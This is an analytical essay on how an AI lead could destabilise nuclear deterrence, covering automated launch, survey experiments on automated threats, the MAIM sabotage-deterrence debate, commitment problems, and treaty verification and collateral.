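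A defense that could stop dozens of warheads would presumably provoke a much stronger reaction. But China may have objected partly because it wanted to weaken South Korea's alliance with the United States. It also put economic pressure on South Korea, the weaker ally, and did not visibly raise its nuclear alert level. The case is therefore better evidence that fear of becoming vulnerable causes disputes than that it brings countries close to war.

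### Faster and more automatic retaliation

A country that can't quickly build or hide more weapons can prepare to fire the ones it has sooner. This costs little, but leaders would have less time to recognize a false alarm. Arms Control Today adds that AI could further shorten the time for human judgment. Preparing to fire sooner can also frighten the other side, and each side may then strike first only because it thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

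Leaders can also let lower-ranking commanders order a launch, so that killing the leaders doesn't prevent retaliation. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for some circumstances, and the Soviet Perimeter system partly automated a similar arrangement. In 2019, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own automated system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind.

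Automation could also make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat against another nuclear power is hard to take seriously, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. That risk wouldn't stop a machine from carrying out the threat unless its programmers had designed it to take retaliation into account. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments, two on the British public and one on members of Parliament.

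All participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a version in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, people would carry it out, and in the other, an AI system would do so automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one form, while the MPs read both in random order.

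| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 in September 2023 | About 1,060 in February 2024 | 117 in October 2024 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | Not significantly (28.2% against 26.3%) |

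In the first survey, 20 percent of participants who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other threat. The second survey was a harder test because it omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

Automation made MPs less willing to defy Russia, even though they didn't think it made a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they were less certain about how an automated system would behave, or thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down. The effect rests on a small sample, since 9 percent of 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people.

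Explicit threats also had more effect than vague ones. In the first survey, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 percent. But explicit threats also made people more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, so a government that made such threats might soon face a better-armed opponent.

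These experiments are about an aggressor trying to keep what it has conquered. A lagging state would mainly want automation to make sure its weapons fired after an attack, and few people would doubt that it wanted to retaliate. But the experiments show that such a state could also be tempted to use a system built for defense to make its threats in other disputes more effective. That might be harder in practice than in the experiments, where participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to prove that its system was switched on and that the government had no secret way to stop it.

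### Last-resort deterrents

A country whose missiles could no longer get through the leader's defenses might threaten mass destruction by other means. Pimpale discusses "doomsday weapons", which would cause enormous and indiscriminate harm without having to get past those defenses. He thinks some could deter even a country with much better AI. But they would endanger the country that built them and many countries with no part in the dispute, which might respond with sanctions. The weapons also couldn't deter the leader unless it knew about them, and it could then prepare for them.

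Russia has already taken a step in this direction with Poseidon, an underwater drone that Russian television revealed in an apparently deliberate leak in 2015. Geist and Lohn interpret the drone as a response to American missile defenses and accurate weapons. Russia began developing it while it still had thousands of ordinary warheads that the United States could not stop, so Poseidon illustrates how a state might react to the fear of losing its deterrent.

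### The threat to disable a rival's AI

A lagging state could also try to stop the lead from growing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would threaten to disable any AI project that seemed likely to give a rival dominance. If each side can carry out the threat, neither can safely race ahead. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

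MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but it relies on acting against a rival's project before it succeeds, while nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it happens. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. It argues that MAIM doesn't require the ability to survive a first strike, or even that the victim know who disabled its project.

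Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China will then act against American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 percent, if the first claim is true).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent, if the first two are true).

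Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will happen as described. If each probability were ten points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. Delaney's numbers are personal judgments, but they show that MAIM can be fairly plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall.

#### Unclear red lines

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Delaney replies that AI research becomes automated gradually, so a country could keep adding automation without ever crossing an obvious line. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic while people direct the work, and a foreign government would struggle to tell exactly when human direction became unimportant. *Refining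 MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that plans to halt AI projects by force assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect in time to stop the project.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the final stage might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if it proved faster. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid.

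This is a fair reply to the claim that deterrence needs precise rules. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while a government has to infer a rival's progress in AI from incomplete intelligence. Vague rules are more dangerous when the two sides might disagree about whether the forbidden thing has happened.

#### Escalation

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a government with poor intelligence might act too early, against a project that was no real threat. They also doubt that MAIM would deter a determined rival. A country that voluntarily stops its AI project loses about as much as it would if another state disabled the project, so it has little reason to stop.

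Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger of acting on bad intelligence comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They propose ways to reduce it, including inspections, talks about red lines, and small, gradual steps that warn a rival before more serious action. A rival that ignored the warnings would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. *Superintelligence Strategy* also advises against protecting AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

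They are right that a race is dangerous with or without MAIM, but that doesn't show that MAIM makes it safer. Preparing to disable foreign AI projects could itself make governments more likely to do it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the risk of escalation rises both in a race and under a deterrence regime meant to prevent one. Pimpale adds that a government might mistake a physical attack on AI facilities for the start of a nuclear attack, and recommends building the most important facilities where that mistake would be less likely.

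#### Acting before the evidence arrives

Disabling a rival's AI would help only if it happened early. Once the leading country had designed its weapons and built its factories, stopping new AI development would leave those weapons in place, and the country could still run its existing models. But early on, a government would have the weakest evidence that its rival would gain a decisive advantage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives several reasons for skepticism, including that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could widen that gap very quickly.

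*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM also requires key decision-makers to already believe in it, and that it probably wouldn't last, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what an AI project needs. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, and want it to hold for some years while governments develop an arrangement that is easier to verify. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

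China has the means to compete in AI, so it might prefer to catch up. Russia can't catch up, which gives it a stronger motive to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of slowing its rivals or stealing their best models.

### Why a treaty is hard to reach

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when war is so costly that some peaceful deal should leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that expects to grow stronger can't convincingly promise not to use its strength against a rival later, so the rival may prefer to fight before the country grows stronger.

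Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 40 points to each side (0.5 × 100 − 10), so both would prefer an even split. But suppose AI will raise one country's chance of winning to 90 percent in five years. Fighting will then be worth 80 points to that country and nothing to its rival, so the stronger country could demand nearly everything. If the weaker country foresees this, it might choose to fight now for 40 points. Both would be better off if the stronger country could bind itself to the even split.

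Nuclear weapons change this calculation by making war far more destructive. If a war today would do 60 points of damage to the weaker country, fighting would be worth −10 to it, and it would rather give way. For nuclear powers, the commitment problem is therefore more likely to lead to arms races, higher alert levels or attempts to hold back a rival's AI than to a deliberate all-out war. But these three responses all make an unintended war more likely.

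Pimpale argues that the leader would compare any treaty with what it could get by waiting, so in this example it might refuse anything below 80 points even though the two sides are equal today. The lagging country might have to offer access to its natural resources and markets, or give up claims in space. Pimpale thinks it should usually accept such terms, because later ones would be worse.

That depends on the leader being confident that its lead will last. If it saw an even chance of losing its lead, waiting would be worth only about 60 points (halfway between 40 and 80), and a much fairer treaty would be possible. An American lead of months, which could reverse, is a better starting point for negotiations than a secure lead of several years.

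#### Limits on interceptors and satellites

Limiting the weapons a first strike needs would be easier than limiting AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Participants at Geist and Lohn's workshops thought governments could monitor sensor platforms even if they couldn't control the AI that interprets the data. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) stresses the limits of traditional arms control for AGI, but those limits apply less to large objects in orbit.

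The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. It let the United States and the Soviet Union protect only two sites each, later reduced to one with 100 interceptors, and banned interceptors in space. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. The withdrawal illustrates the commitment problem, because nothing could hold the United States to the treaty once it wanted to leave.

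Still, a similar treaty today would give the lagging country time. If the leader withdrew, it would need perhaps three to five years to build a large missile defense, and its rival could use those years to add weapons and hide them. The leader would therefore gain much less from withdrawing. Tracking satellites are harder to limit because they also have civilian and conventional military uses. Pimpale recommends that governments develop ways to inspect suspicious satellites before the need becomes urgent.

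#### Verification and collateral

Since the 1970s, nuclear treaties have relied partly on each side's own satellites and spies to detect cheating. A country with much better AI would be better at hiding its cheating, so these methods might stop working when the lagging country most needed them. Pimpale suggests AI inspectors that could examine secret facilities, report whether they had found a violation, and then have their memories erased. Human inspectors from the lagging country would assist the AI inspectors under close supervision.

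The two countries would have difficulty deciding whose AI to use. The leader would worry that a foreign system might secretly store the data it was given, while the lagging country might not be able to tell whether the reports from the leader's system were truthful. A somewhat older model that experts from both countries had studied for a long time might be more acceptable than the best one available.

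Collateral could make cheating less attractive. The leader would put up something valuable, which the lagging country would receive if the leader broke the treaty. Pimpale suggests previous-generation missile designs or the files of an AI model. The technology should be good enough to let the lagging country rebuild its deterrent, but not good enough to tempt it to attack.

The idea is appealing because a leader that intends to comply loses nothing. But the collateral would lose value as technology advanced, so the leader would have to keep replacing it. Designs also take years to turn into weapons, so they would be of little use to a country that received them after its rival was ready to strike. The arrangement therefore has to detect violations early. It would work best alongside limits on interceptors, because those limits would make preparations for a first strike slow and easy to see.

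### When belief is enough

A lagging state might take these risks even if its rival could never disarm it, because it might wrongly believe that the rival's tracking systems work. Geist and Lohn warned of this in 2018, and they thought a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that already works. A country that thinks its rival is close to success has a reason to act first.

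The American fear of a "missile gap" shows that a mistaken belief about a rival's strength can have large effects. In the late 1950s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for them, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false belief contributed to an arms race but not directly to a war, and better satellite photographs eventually corrected it. A similar mistake about AI could be harder to correct, because satellites can't photograph the quality of a rival's AI as they can missile launchers.

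In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI, combined with other technologies, is making it possible to track submarines, missiles and other targets that survive by moving. He compares this to car insurers that track customers' driving through a phone app. The comparison is imperfect because drivers agree to be tracked, while missile crews try to avoid it. But Bracken also says that new military technologies perform unpredictably at first and that rivals soon copy or counter them. If so, governments will often have to make decisions about their nuclear forces without knowing whether a rival's new system works.

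Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. The same problem might arise much earlier, during the AI race. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this research in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. This puts experts in a difficult position, because explaining to governments how powerful AI might become could increase the danger.

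Horowitz is more hopeful, arguing that the more confident a government is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear systems. A president who expects an attack to destroy that ability within minutes has a reason to automate, but having submarines safely at sea gives a president time to check whether a warning is real. He accepts that there is little evidence yet, because countries have only begun to add modern AI to their nuclear systems. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared an attack on its leaders, which fits his argument, but this is only one case.

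If Horowitz is right, some of the lagging state's possible responses are much more dangerous than others. Quieter submarines and well-hidden launchers let its leaders wait before deciding whether to launch, which should make everyone safer, including the leading country. Higher alert and automated launch reduce the time to decide and make everyone less safe. The leading country would have good reason to accept some of its rival's efforts to protect its forces, and to avoid building systems that seem designed to defeat them.

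Horowitz also wants governments to share information about accidents involving military AI, under an arrangement like the 1972 agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous incidents at sea. China, France, Britain and the United States have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today calls on the major nuclear powers to formally commit to this, build automatic barriers against escalation into their command systems, and stop planning for rapid retaliation. The last step would be much easier for the United States than for Russia, which depends more on its land-based missiles.
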